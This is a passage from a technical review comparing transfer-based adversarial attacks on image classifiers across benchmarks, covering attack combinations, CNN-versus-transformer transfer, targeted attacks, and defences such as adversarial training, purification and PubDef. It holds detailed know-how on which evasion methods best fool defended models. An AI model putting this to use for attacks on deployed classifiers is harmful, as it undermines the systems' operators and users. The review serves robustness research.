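| Method at 16/255 | I-FGSM | Stack |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified surrogate | 76.99 | 15.30 |
| SGM | 49.48 | 12.57 |
| LGV | 52.81 | 10.93 |
| RFA | 15.18 | 9.67 |
| DRA | 13.43 | 14.66 |

At this budget, DRA with plain I-FGSM is slightly stronger than the full stack on an unmodified ResNet-50. RFA weakened the stack at 8/255 but now makes it considerably stronger.

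The two benchmarks also agree that DRA beats the Bayesian surrogate when the budget is large and the back-end simple. In TA-Bench, with I-FGSM at 16/255, the Bayesian surrogate left the targets 30.89% accurate, about 17 points more than DRA did. In the review, DRA averaged 82.2% success on the nine targets that the ensemble attacks had not used as surrogates, about 19 points more than the Bayesian surrogate. DRA's first place in the review therefore doesn't contradict TA-Bench, but it applies to these conditions, not to every attack built on DRA.

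Zheng and colleagues found the same sensitivity to the budget. For most attacks, success rose at a similar rate as the budget grew, but DRA and NAA gained more from a large budget and lost more under a small one. They argue that such attacks need a larger perturbation because they have to replace the features of the correct class with others. In their example, a photograph of a dam, LGV needed a budget of only 0.01 (about 2.6 brightness steps) to make the target model classify it as "groyne", a closely related category. DRA and NAA failed at that budget, and the target model's attention shifted away from the dam only at a larger one. The measured sensitivity agrees well with TA-Bench, but a single photograph can only illustrate the explanation, not establish it.

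The perturbation budget cannot be the only reason the stack fails to improve DRA, because at 16/255 target accuracy still rises slightly, from 13.43% to 14.66%. A lower figure was possible, since the stack reduced RFA's from 15.18% to 9.67%. Some part of the stack therefore seems to work poorly with DRA.

DI is one possible cause, because Jiang and Chen found that it reduced transfer from an adversarially trained network, and DRA's training, like adversarial training, penalises large gradients. The stacked transformations may also distort the image too much for the retrained network, which is less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50 even on unaltered images. A third possible cause is patch dropping, which hides half the perturbation from the surrogate at each step and may weaken an attack that relies on large changes. Li and colleagues did not test these explanations separately. Five more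 runs with the DRA surrogate, each leaving out one ingredient of the stack, would start to separate them.

### Pairs of attacks in BlackboxBench

Zheng and colleagues covered a wider range of attacks but combined only two at a time. They tested 98 of the 105 possible pairs of 15 attacks that change the input, the optimiser, the loss or the surrogate, using untargeted attacks with a pixel budget. Most pairs were stronger than the individual attacks.

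Pairs that included SIA, which transforms separate blocks of the image, did best, with an average success rate of 75.1%. The strongest pair, at 78.5%, combined SIA with an ensemble attack that averages the surrogates' logits. SIA with CWA came second at 77.1%, so CWA's more elaborate way of combining surrogates did no better than plain averaging here. Because both pairs used several separately trained networks as surrogates, their lead over pairs with a single network reflects the extra surrogates as well as how well the methods work together.

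SIA combined less well with LGV and the Bayesian surrogate, even though these were among the strongest attacks individually. Zheng and colleagues suggest that networks sampled around one set of weights classify SIA's heavily transformed images less accurately than fully trained networks do. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation for SI. Measuring how often the sampled networks still classify SIA's transformed images correctly would test Zheng and colleagues' explanation directly.

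The result is compatible with TA-Bench, where the Bayesian surrogate worked well with the stack, because TA-Bench used different transformations and did not compare the Bayesian surrogate with an ensemble of separately trained networks.

Zheng and colleagues advise starting with the strongest individual attack and adding one that works well with it. However, the strongest attack on a simple back-end can fall behind on a better one, as DRA did. Testing attacks only in pairs can also miss conflicts that appear when more are combined, as happened with SI in TA-Bench.

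### Searching through combinations of transformations

Yun, Weingarten and colleagues (2024), in *The Ultimate Combo*, searched far more combinations within the input family. They collected 46 image augmentations, most of them designed for training classifiers, and added Admix and the popular trio of DI, SI and TI. From these they chose seven options for an exhaustive search:

- conversion to greyscale;
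- CutOut, which blanks out a rectangle;
- sharpening;
- restyling the picture with a neural network;
- AutoAugment, which uses a trained network to choose transformations;
- Admix;
- the trio.

Yun and colleagues tested all 128 on/off combinations of seven options, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, MI as the optimiser, ten steps and a budget of 16/255. They compared every pair of combinations that differed in only one option. Adding an option usually improved transfer or left it unchanged, with restyling and sharpening as the exceptions. The best combination used every option except restyling.

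This seems to conflict with TA-Bench, where adding SI or Admix to the stack made it weaker. The two experiments combined transformations differently, however. TA-Bench used serial composition, in which each transformation alters the output of the one before. Yun and colleagues mostly used parallel composition, which applies each transformation to its own copy of the image and averages the gradients. For two transformations, the gradients are

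serial: ∇J(f(T₂(T₁(x))), y)

parallel: ½·[ ∇J(f(T₁(x)), y) + ∇J(f(T₂(x)), y) ]

Parallel composition needs more gradient evaluations but distorts each copy less. When Yun and colleagues applied the augmentations from their search in series, average success was 26.1%, compared with 88.9% in parallel. The surrogate correctly labelled 21.0% of the images transformed in series and 82.4% of those transformed in parallel. This supports the view that too much distortion can ruin an attack, and suggests that SI might have helped TA-Bench's stack if it had been applied to a separate copy of the image. Serial composition is not always harmful, since TA-Bench's best stack uses it.

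The rule that more augmentations help also has exceptions. In a test before their exhaustive search, Yun and colleagues found that adding CutMix, which pastes in a region from another photograph, reduced the trio's average success from 81.8% to 54.0%. The search included only the best performer from each category, so the rule applies only to augmentations that have already proved useful.

Yun and colleagues could not test every combination of 48 options, so they used a genetic search, which repeatedly recombines and alters the most successful combinations. The search selected 33 augmentations. The table compares the resulting attack with others by average success rate (%) over several surrogates.

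| Attack | Gradient evaluations per image | Normally trained targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DI, SI and TI | 50 | 82.1 | 77.4 |
| DI, SI and TI, with greyscale | 100 | 86.2 | 83.1 |
| DI, SI and TI, with VT | 1,050 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| TA-Bench's transformations, with MI | 100 | 85.0 | 65.4 |
| Best combination from exhaustive search | 300 | 89.6 | 85.3 |
| Combination from genetic search | 1,650 | 92.6 | 91.8 |

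Greyscale added more to the trio than VT did, with less than a tenth of VT's total computation, so the number of gradients cannot explain its larger gain. The genetic combination also does not seem to need all 165 of its copies per step, because a random sample of 30 transferred about as well. A more serious reservation is that both searches selected combinations by their success on the same target models used in the results, which an attacker without queries could not do.

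This ranking also depends on the budget. At 8/255, with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, TA-Bench's transformations averaged 87.1% on six undefended CNNs, against 85.2% for the genetic combination, and needed about a sixteenth as many gradient evaluations. The genetic combination did much better on the vision transformer, at 52.6% against 32.3%, and on the adversarially trained targets. Part of TA-Bench's efficiency comes from longer runs. Yun and colleagues found that its transformations transferred poorly after ten steps, so they ran that attack for 100, which let it draw new random transformations many more times.

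### The missing three-way designs

None of these experiments tests every combination of optimiser, input change and surrogate. TA-Bench tests combinations of optimisers and input changes on unmodified networks, but it tests modified surrogates with only two back-ends. Those back-ends differ in five ingredients, so the results cannot show which ingredient hinders DRA. BlackboxBench covers all three families but combines only two at a time. Yun and colleagues used ordinary surrogates and kept MI as the optimiser throughout their search. Wang and colleagues excluded combinations across categories from their review.

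*Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* (2026) combines four base attacks with ensemble and model-side methods in 16 configurations on ResNet-50. Each base attack is either an optimiser or an input transformation, so the experiment does not test combinations of the two.

The most useful missing experiment would include the newer methods that perform best in each family. Three optimisers (MI, PGN and MEF), three transformations (DI, BSR and OPS) and four versions of ResNet-50 (unmodified, Bayesian, DRA and adversarially trained) give 36 combinations, or 72 at two budgets. It would also need a targeted version, because the combination experiments described here were untargeted.

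Such a design would also have to control computation, because combining these methods can multiply the number of gradient evaluations. Simply combining PGN's 40 gradients with BSR's 20 copies would need 800 evaluations per step. Giving each of PGN's neighbours its own random BSR transformation would keep the total at 40.

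## Benchmarks across undefended target architectures

An attacker who cannot query the target model usually doesn't know its architecture either, so an attack that works only on architectures similar to its surrogate's is of limited use. Testing on two or three similar CNNs won't reveal this weakness. Wang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison so far, testing more than a hundred attacks on the same set of networks.

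### Seven unseen targets from one ResNet-50

Wang and colleagues crafted most of their adversarial images on ResNet-50 from the 1,000 competition images, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps. Their targets include seven undefended networks that the attack never used: three CNNs (VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3) and four transformers (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin). The averages in this table cover only these seven networks. The published averages also include five defences and ResNet-50 itself, where success is not transfer. All figures are success rates in per cent.

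| Family | Attack | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | I-FGSM | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 11.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 19.6 |
| Optimiser | MI | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 22.5 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 34.3 |
| Optimiser | VT | 70.8 | 66.9 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 47.0 | 54.5 | 53.5 | 54.6 |
| Optimiser | PGN | 88.7 | 86.3 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 68.7 | 76.9 | 73.6 | 75.7 |
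| Optimiser | MEF | 95.3 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 80.8 | 88.7 | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Input | DI | 71.0 | 66.2 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 39.7 | 49.5 | 45.3 | 50.9 |
| Input | DeCoWA | 98.7 | 97.7 | 94.2 | 59.8 | 63.9 | 82.6 | 75.6 | 81.8 |
| Input | L2T | 95.1 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 63.2 | 80.6 | 88.0 | 86.4 | 85.5 |
| Input | OPS | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 95.3 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 96.5 |
| Surrogate | SGM | 73.2 | 75.7 | 45.9 | 18.9 | 33.5 | 41.1 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
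| Surrogate | BPA | 96.9 | 94.5 | 84.9 | 41.4 | 50.2 | 75.1 | 65.3 | 72.6 |
| Surrogate | DRA | 96.8 | 97.8 | 95.0 | 75.3 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 86.4 | 88.2 |

Leaving out the surrogate and the defences changes some comparisons. In the published averages, DRA leads MEF by 8.9 points and L2T by 10.0. On the seven undefended targets, those leads shrink to 1.5 and 2.8 points, so most of DRA's advantage comes from defended models. With only 1,000 images, the order of these three attacks remains uncertain. Among the optimisers, PGN (75.7%) loses second place to FGSRA (75.8%), which samples neighbours in the frequency domain. OPS beats every other attack in the three families on all seven targets.

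An attack's family is a poor predictor of how well it transfers, because results vary much more within each family than between the families' best members. Optimisers range from 19.6% for I-FGSM to 86.7% for MEF, input transformations from 31.1% for TI to 96.5% for OPS, and changes to the surrogate from 34.5% for the alignment network attack to 88.2%. The alignment network attack adds almost nothing to MI, and TI scores below MI even though it used MI as its optimiser.

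Wang and colleagues warn that direct comparisons across families may mislead, because the methods are not mutually exclusive. In their own tests, input transformations and changes to the surrogate used MI as the back-end, whereas a new optimiser replaced MI. The OPS result therefore measures a transformation combined with momentum, while the MEF result measures an optimiser working on untransformed images and an unmodified network. An attacker could also run MEF on transformed images. They nevertheless remark that input transformations often outperform optimisers, which is true of the methods as tested but doesn't show that transforming the input is more effective than changing the optimiser.

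Another reason for caution is that Wang and colleagues' tables list only success rates, although they recommend that future papers report how much computation an attack needs. With the settings of the original papers, MI, DI, SGM and BPA need ten gradient evaluations per image, MEF about 200, VT 210 and PGN 400. BPA looks much better than its rank suggests when computation is counted, because it comes within about three points of PGN with a fortieth of the gradient evaluations and no training. DRA also needs only ten evaluations per image, but after 20 epochs of retraining.

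OPS grows stronger with more draws but also needs more computation, which may explain part of its eight-point lead over DRA. The lead is also hard to generalise to other experiments because results depend on the surrogate's weights. Wang and colleagues recommend the updated ResNet weights in torchvision, a widely used software library, because they were trained with stronger data augmentation and give more robust networks.

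### From a CNN to a transformer

Every attack in the table has its lowest success rate on ViT. MI succeeds on 57.9% of images against VGG-16 but only 14.5% against ViT. I-FGSM succeeds on just 7.5% against ViT, and some of those may be images that ViT would misclassify without an attack. Visformer, which uses convolutional layers in its early stages, is the easiest of the four transformers to fool for nine of the twelve attacks. This is consistent with the idea that attacks transfer better between models with shared components, but four networks are too few to establish it.

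All four attacks have a lower average success rate on the four transformers than on the three CNNs, but the size of the gap varies. MI succeeds on 49.6% of images on the CNNs and 22.8% on the transformers, a gap of 26.8 points. The gap is 34.1 points for BPA (92.1% against 58.0%), 14.5 for DRA (96.5% against 82.0%) and 3.9 for OPS (98.7% against 94.8%).

A success rate near 100% leaves little room for a gap between architectures, so the OPS results don't establish that the difference has been removed. OPS fails on 1.2% of images against VGG-16 and 9.4% against ViT, nearly eight times as many, while the failure rate for MI only doubles, from 42.1% to 85.5%. Percentage points matter more to an attacker, and a 90.6% success rate on ViT using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate is a large practical advance. The result is less clear as evidence of what the two networks have in common.

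The choice of targets can also reverse a ranking. DeCoWA beats L2T on the three CNNs, by 96.9% to 93.3%, but loses on the transformers, by 70.5% to 79.6%. Similarly, BPA leads AWT, which tunes the surrogate's weights as the attack runs, by almost three points on the CNNs but trails it by more than 16 on the transformers. In both cases, a method paper that tested only CNNs, as many did before 2021, would have ranked the attack that is weaker against transformers higher.

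Trained generators show an extreme form of the same weakness. The best one in the review, LTP (learning transferable adversarial perturbations), trains a network to push the surrogate's internal features away from those of the original image. It averages 87.5% over the seven targets, close to DRA's average, and reaches 99.0% on the three CNNs but only 53.5% on ViT.

Li and colleagues tested the same generator in TA-Bench, under the name GAPF, and compared it with their best stack of optimiser and input transformations. The surrogate was ResNet-152 and the budget was 8/255. The two attacks did about equally well on VGG-19, cutting its accuracy to 6.20% with GAPF and 7.14% with the stack. On four transformers, average accuracy was 81.2% under GAPF and 45.8% under the stack. Over ten targets, average accuracy was 31.1% under the stack, 52.9% under GAPF and 68% to 80% under the other generators.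 The smaller budget probably hurts the generators, but it applied to the stack as well.

### From a transformer to a CNN

Wang and colleagues ran the attacks designed for transformers with ViT as the surrogate and the same budget and number of steps. TGR, which discards extreme token gradients, succeeded on an average of 68.9% of images on the four CNNs and 68.5% on the three other transformers. LL2S reached 84.3% and 85.8%, respectively. FPR, which refines the forward pass, did better on the CNNs (73.1%) than on the transformers (64.2%). None of these attacks shows the large drop in success on the other architecture that MI and BPA show when the surrogate is ResNet-50.

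These results don't isolate the effect of transfer direction, because the attacks run on ViT differ from those run on ResNet-50. In TA-Bench, a cleaner test, Li and colleagues ran SGM on their stack from both ResNet-50 and ViT-B, with the same 5,000 images and a budget of 8/255. The table gives target accuracy in per cent, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Target model | From ResNet-50 | From ViT-B |
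|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | – | 30.00 |
| VGG-19 | 2.72 | 28.32 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.92 | 36.40 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.42 | 37.24 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.52 | 33.66 |
| ViT-B | 48.32 | – |
| DeiT-B | 47.64 | 28.76 |
| BEiT-B | 36.82 | 15.60 |
| Swin-B | 47.66 | 23.26 |
| MLP-Mixer-B | 38.70 | 25.92 |

Li and colleagues conclude that transfer from transformers to CNNs seems easier than the reverse, and the figures support this. Images crafted on ViT-B left the five CNNs 28% to 37% accurate, while those crafted on ResNet-50 left the four transformers 37% to 48% accurate. ViT-B is also the safer choice for an attacker who knows nothing about the target, since its worst result left the target 37.24% accurate, compared with 48.32% for ResNet-50.

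ViT-B is less clearly the better surrogate on average. The published averages, 28.80% for ViT-B and 31.97% for ResNet-50, cover different targets because neither surrogate is tested against itself. ResNet-50's average includes ViT-B, its hardest target, which raises the average. On the eight targets they share, the two are nearly tied, at 28.6% for ViT-B and 29.9% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50 does better on all four shared CNNs and ViT-B on the three transformers and MLP-Mixer, so using a surrogate related to the target still helps.

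The apparent barrier between CNNs and transformers may partly be a difference between old and new networks. The ResNet-50 images left VGG-19 and Inception-v3, both designed in the mid-2010s, with almost no accuracy. The much newer CNNs EfficientNetV2-M and ConvNeXt-B kept an accuracy of almost 30%, closer to BEiT-B's 37% than to VGG-19's 3%. The three unseen CNNs in the review are all of the older kind, while its transformers date from 2020 onwards. Its 27-point gap for MI therefore reflects newer designs and training methods as well as architecture, and would probably have been smaller if the targets had included ConvNeXt.

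ConvNeXt, a fully convolutional network that borrows several design principles from transformers, is also a surprisingly good surrogate, nearly as effective as ViT-B. With the stack alone, adversarial images from ConvNeXt-B left nine other networks 33.64% accurate on average, compared with 32.74% for ViT-B and 35.70% for ResNet-50. On 15 further networks, eight of them transformers, the figures were 42.48% for ConvNeXt-B, 42.13% for ViT-B and 52.38% for ResNet-50.

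In TA-Bench, adding LinBP to the attack on ConvNeXt-B reduced average accuracy to 18.81%. Only SE, which treats a transformer's successive blocks as separate classifiers, reduced it further, to 18.61% with DeiT-B as the surrogate. On the 15 additional networks, LinBP on ConvNeXt-B gave the lowest average accuracy, 30.81%.

LinBP alone does not explain this result. With plain I-FGSM, it slightly weakened the attack from ConvNeXt-B. Adding it to the stack on EfficientNetV2-M greatly weakened the attack, raising average target accuracy from 52.98% to 90.10%. Li and colleagues tuned hyperparameters separately for each surrogate on a validation set, so careless tuning is unlikely to be the cause. The effect of a backward rule evidently depends heavily on the surrogate, which a benchmark with a single surrogate cannot detect.

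### Twelve surrogates against twelve targets

In BlackboxBench, Zheng and colleagues studied the role of architecture more systematically by testing whether similarity of design predicts transfer in general. Mahmood, Mahmood and van Dijk had reported in 2021 that transfer between vision transformers and other networks was unexpectedly low. Zheng and colleagues took three sizes or versions from each of two convolutional families, ResNet and ConvNeXt, and two self-attention families, ViT and Swin. They used each of the twelve networks as both surrogate and target, and measured transfer for all 144 pairs under several untargeted attacks, including DI and RAP.

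Modern networks were no safer than the old ResNets on the diagonal of the matrix, where the attack targets the surrogate itself. A network that resists transferred images well is therefore not necessarily robust to direct attacks, and its resistance to transfer depends on which surrogate the attacker has.

Adversarial images transferred at a substantial rate within every family. Transfer between families was uneven, and the type of network did not explain the differences. Of the other families, ConvNeXt transferred best to ResNet, as one would expect because both are CNNs. But ConvNeXt and Swin also transferred well to each other, although ConvNeXt uses convolution and Swin uses self-attention. Zheng and colleagues conclude that architectural similarity is neither a reliable nor a measurable predictor of transfer.

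This is compatible with the other benchmarks if "similarity" means the broad division into CNNs and transformers. Belonging to the same family seems to help, since transfer within families was never negligible. The ConvNeXt–Swin result is consistent with ConvNeXt's strength as a surrogate in TA-Bench, and suggests that shared design principles or training methods can matter more than whether a model uses convolution or attention. The matrix can't separate these explanations, because the families differ in many ways.

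Zheng and colleagues propose a different predictor, which they call adversarial divergence. Its premise is that images transfer between two networks when the same perturbations harm both. For each network, they define a probability distribution over all the perturbations δ that the budget allows for an image x. It gives more probability to the more harmful ones:

log P(δ | x) ≈ −λ·L(δ, x) + constant

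L is an adversarial loss that falls as the attack gets closer to success, and λ controls how strongly the distribution favours successful perturbations. Finding real adversarial examples for every image would take too long, so Zheng and colleagues sample perturbations at random within the budget, score them with this formula, and train a generative network to reproduce the resulting distribution.

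They then compare the distribution of the surrogate s with that of the target t through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another:

D(s, t) = average of log[ Pₛ(δ | x) / Pₜ(δ | x) ], with δ drawn from Pₛ

If the same perturbations harm both networks, the ratio is near 1 and D is near zero. If the perturbations most probable under the surrogate are improbable under the target, D is large. The estimate uses 100,000 random samples. D(s, t) generally differs from D(t, s), which is an advantage because transfer isn't symmetric either.

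The last step rescales the result to a range from 0 to 1:

q(s, t) = 1 / log₂ D(s, t)

AD(s, t) = 1 − q(s, t) / (largest q in the matrix)

Suppose the closest pair in a matrix has D = 16 and another pair has D = 256. Their values of q are 1/4 and 1/8, so the adversarial divergence is 0 for the closest pair and 0.5 for the other.

In the comparison of the matrices, network pairs with more transfer had lower adversarial divergence, including pairs that the division into CNNs and transformers fails to explain. Adversarial divergence therefore describes the data better than architecture family does. But it measures whether two networks share harmful perturbations, which is nearly what transfer means, so it explains less than it may seem to and doesn't show why ConvNeXt and Swin share them.

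The rescaling also has two problems. The value for one pair depends on the largest q in the matrix, so adding another network can change every number. The formula also works only when D is greater than 1. For two identical networks, D is zero, log₂ D is minus infinity and q is zero, which would give a divergence of 1, the value for the most dissimilar networks. The diagonal therefore has to be handled separately. The unscaled D would avoid both problems.

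An attacker who cannot query a hidden target model cannot compute the measure for it, because the calculation needs the target's loss. Zheng and colleagues suggest that such an attacker use the measure to choose an ensemble, by leaving out surrogates that are too similar to the others. They also suggest that an attacker who can query the target adjust the surrogate until its distribution resembles the target's.

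### Targeted attacks

For a targeted attack to transfer, the surrogate and the target must respond similarly both to changes that damage the correct class and to features of the chosen class. Targeted success rates are sharply lower for most attacks, even though Wang and colleagues allow 300 steps instead of ten.

Four input transformations designed for targeted attacks were compared with five general ones. The object-based diverse input method (ODI) renders the image on the surface of a random three-dimensional object before computing the gradient. The self-universality attack (SU) uses random crops together with the whole image, and IDAA mixes local regions. The Everywhere attack splits the image into regions and tries to put evidence of the chosen class in each one. STM, one of the general methods, mixes the image with a restyled copy. The averages below, in per cent, again cover the seven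 unseen targets, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate.

| Attack | Designed for targeted attacks | Untargeted, 10 steps | Targeted, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2T | no | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| Everywhere | yes | – | 54.0 |
| BSR | no | 84.5 | 27.0 |
| DeCoWA | no | 81.8 | 25.9 |
| OPS | no | 96.5 | 23.7 |
| ODI | yes | – | 21.9 |
| STM | no | 79.3 | 15.1 |
| IDAA | yes | – | 11.3 |
| SU | yes | – | 5.4 |

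The review's table contradicts its claims that Everywhere is the state of the art on nearly all the models and that purpose-built transformations generally outperform general ones. L2T has a published average of 56.6%, against 41.3% for Everywhere, and leads on every undefended network, by margins ranging from 16 points on MobileNet-v2 to 35 on Inception-v3. The other three purpose-built attacks all score lower than BSR, DeCoWA and OPS. Everywhere is the only purpose-built attack whose special design clearly seems to help, and even this comparison ignores differences in computation.

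Visformer assigned the chosen class to 93.6% of L2T's targeted images, which were made in 300 steps, but misclassified only 88.0% of its untargeted images, which were made in ten. An image assigned the chosen class is also misclassified, so the 300-step images were better even by the untargeted standard. L2T can therefore do better with more computation than the ten-step table shows. One possible reason is that L2T learns which transformations to use during the attack, and ten steps give it little time to learn.

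OPS falls from first place to the middle of the table. It produced the chosen class on only 84.4% of images on ResNet-50 itself, whereas L2T, BSR and DeCoWA all reached 100%, so some of its failures occur before transfer. Its heavily altered copies of each image may make the chosen class harder to produce, although the review doesn't test this. Momentum may also weaken several of these attacks, since they use MI, which achieved almost no targeted transfer in Zhao and colleagues' test.

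Results for changes to the loss vary just as widely. Clean feature mixup (CFM), which mixes the surrogate's internal features with those of unaltered images, averages 47.6%. The simple logit attack, which maximises the score of the chosen class, averages 14.6%. FFT, another feature method, averages only 9.2%, which conflicts with Wang and colleagues' inference that attacks on intermediate features consistently beat attacks on the final scores. The feature loss BFA was among the best untargeted attacks at about 81%, but falls to 3.7% in the targeted setting, because pushing features away from the correct class does little to move the image towards a particular other class.

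Training helps more reliably. M3D, a generator trained against two classifiers at once, averages 61.9%, second only to L2T. The Bayesian surrogate averages 53.1%. By contrast, a plain ensemble succeeded on about 99% of images against ResNet-50, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3, but on no more than 0.9% against any of the four transformers.

Zheng and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about retraining. They gave targeted attacks 300 steps, a logit-based loss and twice the usual budget, but most still failed to transfer. Retrained surrogates greatly narrowed the gap, and the Bayesian surrogate did best. Their benchmark doesn't include L2T or Everywhere, so its top result doesn't contradict the review's.

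### Results from later in 2026

Newer papers report further gains, and readers can use the review to judge some of their baselines. *Latent Transfer Attack* (March 2026) searches for adversarial images in a generative model's latent space, the compact code from which the model reconstructs a picture. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, it averages 86.5% on ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and Swin-T, 13.7 points more than the best baseline.

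The newer paper's set-up appears close to that of Wang and colleagues. Both papers tested GI-FGSM, a variant of MI that warms up the momentum before the attack begins, and its success rates differ by at most about three points on the seven networks common to both. The best baseline in the newer paper averages 72.8% on transformers, whereas Wang and colleagues measured 79.6% for L2T, 81.6% for MEF, 82.0% for DRA and 94.8% for OPS in their similar set-up. The new attack seems to improve on its baselines and to be slightly better than MEF and DRA, but weaker than OPS.

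*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports lower success rates than the review for P2FA, one of the review's strongest feature losses. With an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, P2FA succeeded on 41.0% of images on ConvNeXt-B, 33.4% on Swin-B and 16.2% on ViT-B, whereas the review reports 83.2% on a Swin and 43.7% on a ViT. *Shared Vulnerabilities* kept only images that all its models had classified correctly, and used a budget of 4/255 in at least one experiment. A smaller budget could explain much of the difference. In both papers, the attack succeeded more often on the Swin than on the ViT.

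In September, *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds* reported results on nine undefended and three defended networks, using 5,000 images and ResNet-50 as the surrogate. In one configuration, its method, MABT, raised the average success rate of a base attack from about 15% to 52.5% across all twelve networks, and from 17.5% to 57.2% on the nine undefended ones. Success rates again differed greatly between old and new architectures, with 93.0% on DenseNet but 27.4% on DeiT-S and 18.7% on ConViT-B.

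The same configuration includes AWT, which raises the undefended average by only three points, to 20.3%. In the review, AWT averaged 80.9%, compared with 34.3% for MI. The base attack here is much weaker than MI and the targets are different, but the gains differ so much that AWT probably did not run with equivalent settings in both benchmarks. MABT's lead over AWT is therefore much less informative than its gain over the base attack.

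## Tests on defended models and commercial services

Most of DRA's lead over MEF and L2T in the 2026 review comes from five defended models. Many attacks that mislead ordinary classifiers have almost no effect on some defended ones, so including defended models can change the ranking considerably.

### How the defences work

Adversarial training makes the classifier itself harder to mislead. Zhao and colleagues tested three adversarially trained networks, AT, FD and AT2. AT and FD were trained on images with perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value, and AT2 on images with perturbations of L2 norm up to 3. FD also has layers that remove noise from its internal features.

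Input purification tries to clean the image before classification, without changing the classifier. HGD is a denoising network trained to make a cleaned image's internal features match those of the original. NRP compares pixels as well as features, and was trained on images attacked with a feature loss. DiffPure adds random noise to the image, then removes it, and ideally the perturbation too, with a diffusion model. Many image generators use this type of network.

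Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. If that label has a clear lead over the others, no perturbation below a calculable size can change the result. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) note in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* that defences with such guarantees often require too much computation to use in practice.

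Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, designed a defence specifically against transfer attacks. They assume an attacker who can download public models but cannot train one or send many queries. Such an attacker has a finite list of options, each a pair of one surrogate and one attack algorithm. PubDef trains a single network on images from these pairs:

minimise over the weights: E[ J(f(x), y) + Σᵢ πᵢ·J(f(xᵢ), y) ]

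Here xᵢ is the adversarial image from pair i, and πᵢ is the probability that the attacker chooses that pair. The adversarial images depend only on the public surrogates, whereas in ordinary adversarial training they depend on the network's current weights.

Sitawarin and colleagues first considered a defender who trains a separate network against each of four surrogates and picks one of the networks at random. When the attacker and defender both used their best strategies, the defender's accuracy was 73.0%. A single network trained against all four surrogates had an accuracy between 90.4% and 96.3%, depending on the surrogate.

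For ImageNet, PubDef uses only three surrogates: an ordinary network, an adversarially trained one and one trained to withstand image corruption. Sitawarin and colleagues found that a surrogate's training procedure mattered more for the defence than its architecture. They tested PubDef with 24 public models and 11 attacks. Under the most damaging combination of model and attack, PubDef labelled about 62% of ImageNet images correctly, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture. PubDef's accuracy on unaltered images was 78.6%, only about two points below an undefended network's.

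### Success on a model that already errs

Defended classifiers often make more mistakes than ordinary ones before any attack. In Zhao and colleagues' test, PGD "succeeded" on 22.1% of images against AT, but AT mislabelled 22.2% of the unaltered images. PGD therefore achieved nothing measurable. A fairer measure is the share of correct answers that the attack destroys:

share lost ≈ (success rate − clean error) / (1 − clean error)

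where the clean error is the error rate on unaltered images. The formula is approximate because a perturbation can also turn a wrong label into the right one.

The table gives success rates in per cent, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a budget of 16/255. RFA appears twice, once with a lightly robust surrogate (trained with an L2 limit of 0.1) and once with a strongly robust one (trained with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value). IAA, the intrinsic adversarial attack, tunes the surrogate's activation functions and skip connections. CDA and GAPF are trained generators.

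| Attack | HGD | NRP | DiffPure | AT | AT2 | PubDef |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 2.0 | 9.8 | 8.3 | 22.2 | 23.0 | 4.6 |
| PGD | 84.5 | 78.9 | 13.1 | 22.1 | 61.2 | 48.7 |
| MI | 87.5 | 49.4 | 21.4 | 22.6 | 64.9 | 60.8 |
| DI | 98.9 | 81.4 | 16.1 | 22.9 | 62.3 | 85.5 |
| NAA | 97.2 | 76.8 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 66.2 | 89.2 |
| IAA | 99.9 | 65.4 | 20.6 | 23.0 | 65.5 | 95.7 |
| RFA, lightly robust | 99.4 | 34.8 | 43.8 | 24.8 | 67.6 | 93.9 |
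| RFA, strongly robust | 72.8 | 21.0 | 69.4 | 62.0 | 87.3 | 62.7 |
| CDA | 99.9 | 3.9 | 62.0 | 26.0 | 73.2 | 98.1 |
| GAPF | 99.8 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 23.4 | 67.7 | 99.3 |

Only the strongly robust version of RFA raised AT's error by more than four points. By the formula, it turned about 51% of AT's correct answers into errors. Even PGD did this to about half of AT2's correct answers, probably because the perturbations were far larger than those AT2 was trained to resist. PGD's average change of 10 brightness steps gives an L2 norm of about 15 on a 224 by 224 image, five times AT2's training limit.

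PubDef also did badly here, but Zhao and colleagues attacked it with four times the perturbation budget its developers had used. Their results therefore don't contradict the developers' 62%, but they do show how quickly PubDef's protection fades outside the range it was built for.

The purifiers fail against different attacks, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that this is because each works best on the kind of perturbation it was trained on. NRP was trained on smooth, large-scale patterns like those that generators produce, while DiffPure removes fine noise. The results for CDA fit this explanation, since it is among the weakest attacks on NRP and among the strongest on DiffPure. The results for GAP and BIA, two other generators, fit less well. Against DiffPure they succeeded on only 16.8% and 20.0% of images, slightly less than MI.

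With NRP in place, the classifier also made fewer errors on images attacked by GAP, BIA and CDA than on clean images, possibly because NRP damages images that have no adversarial perturbation to remove.

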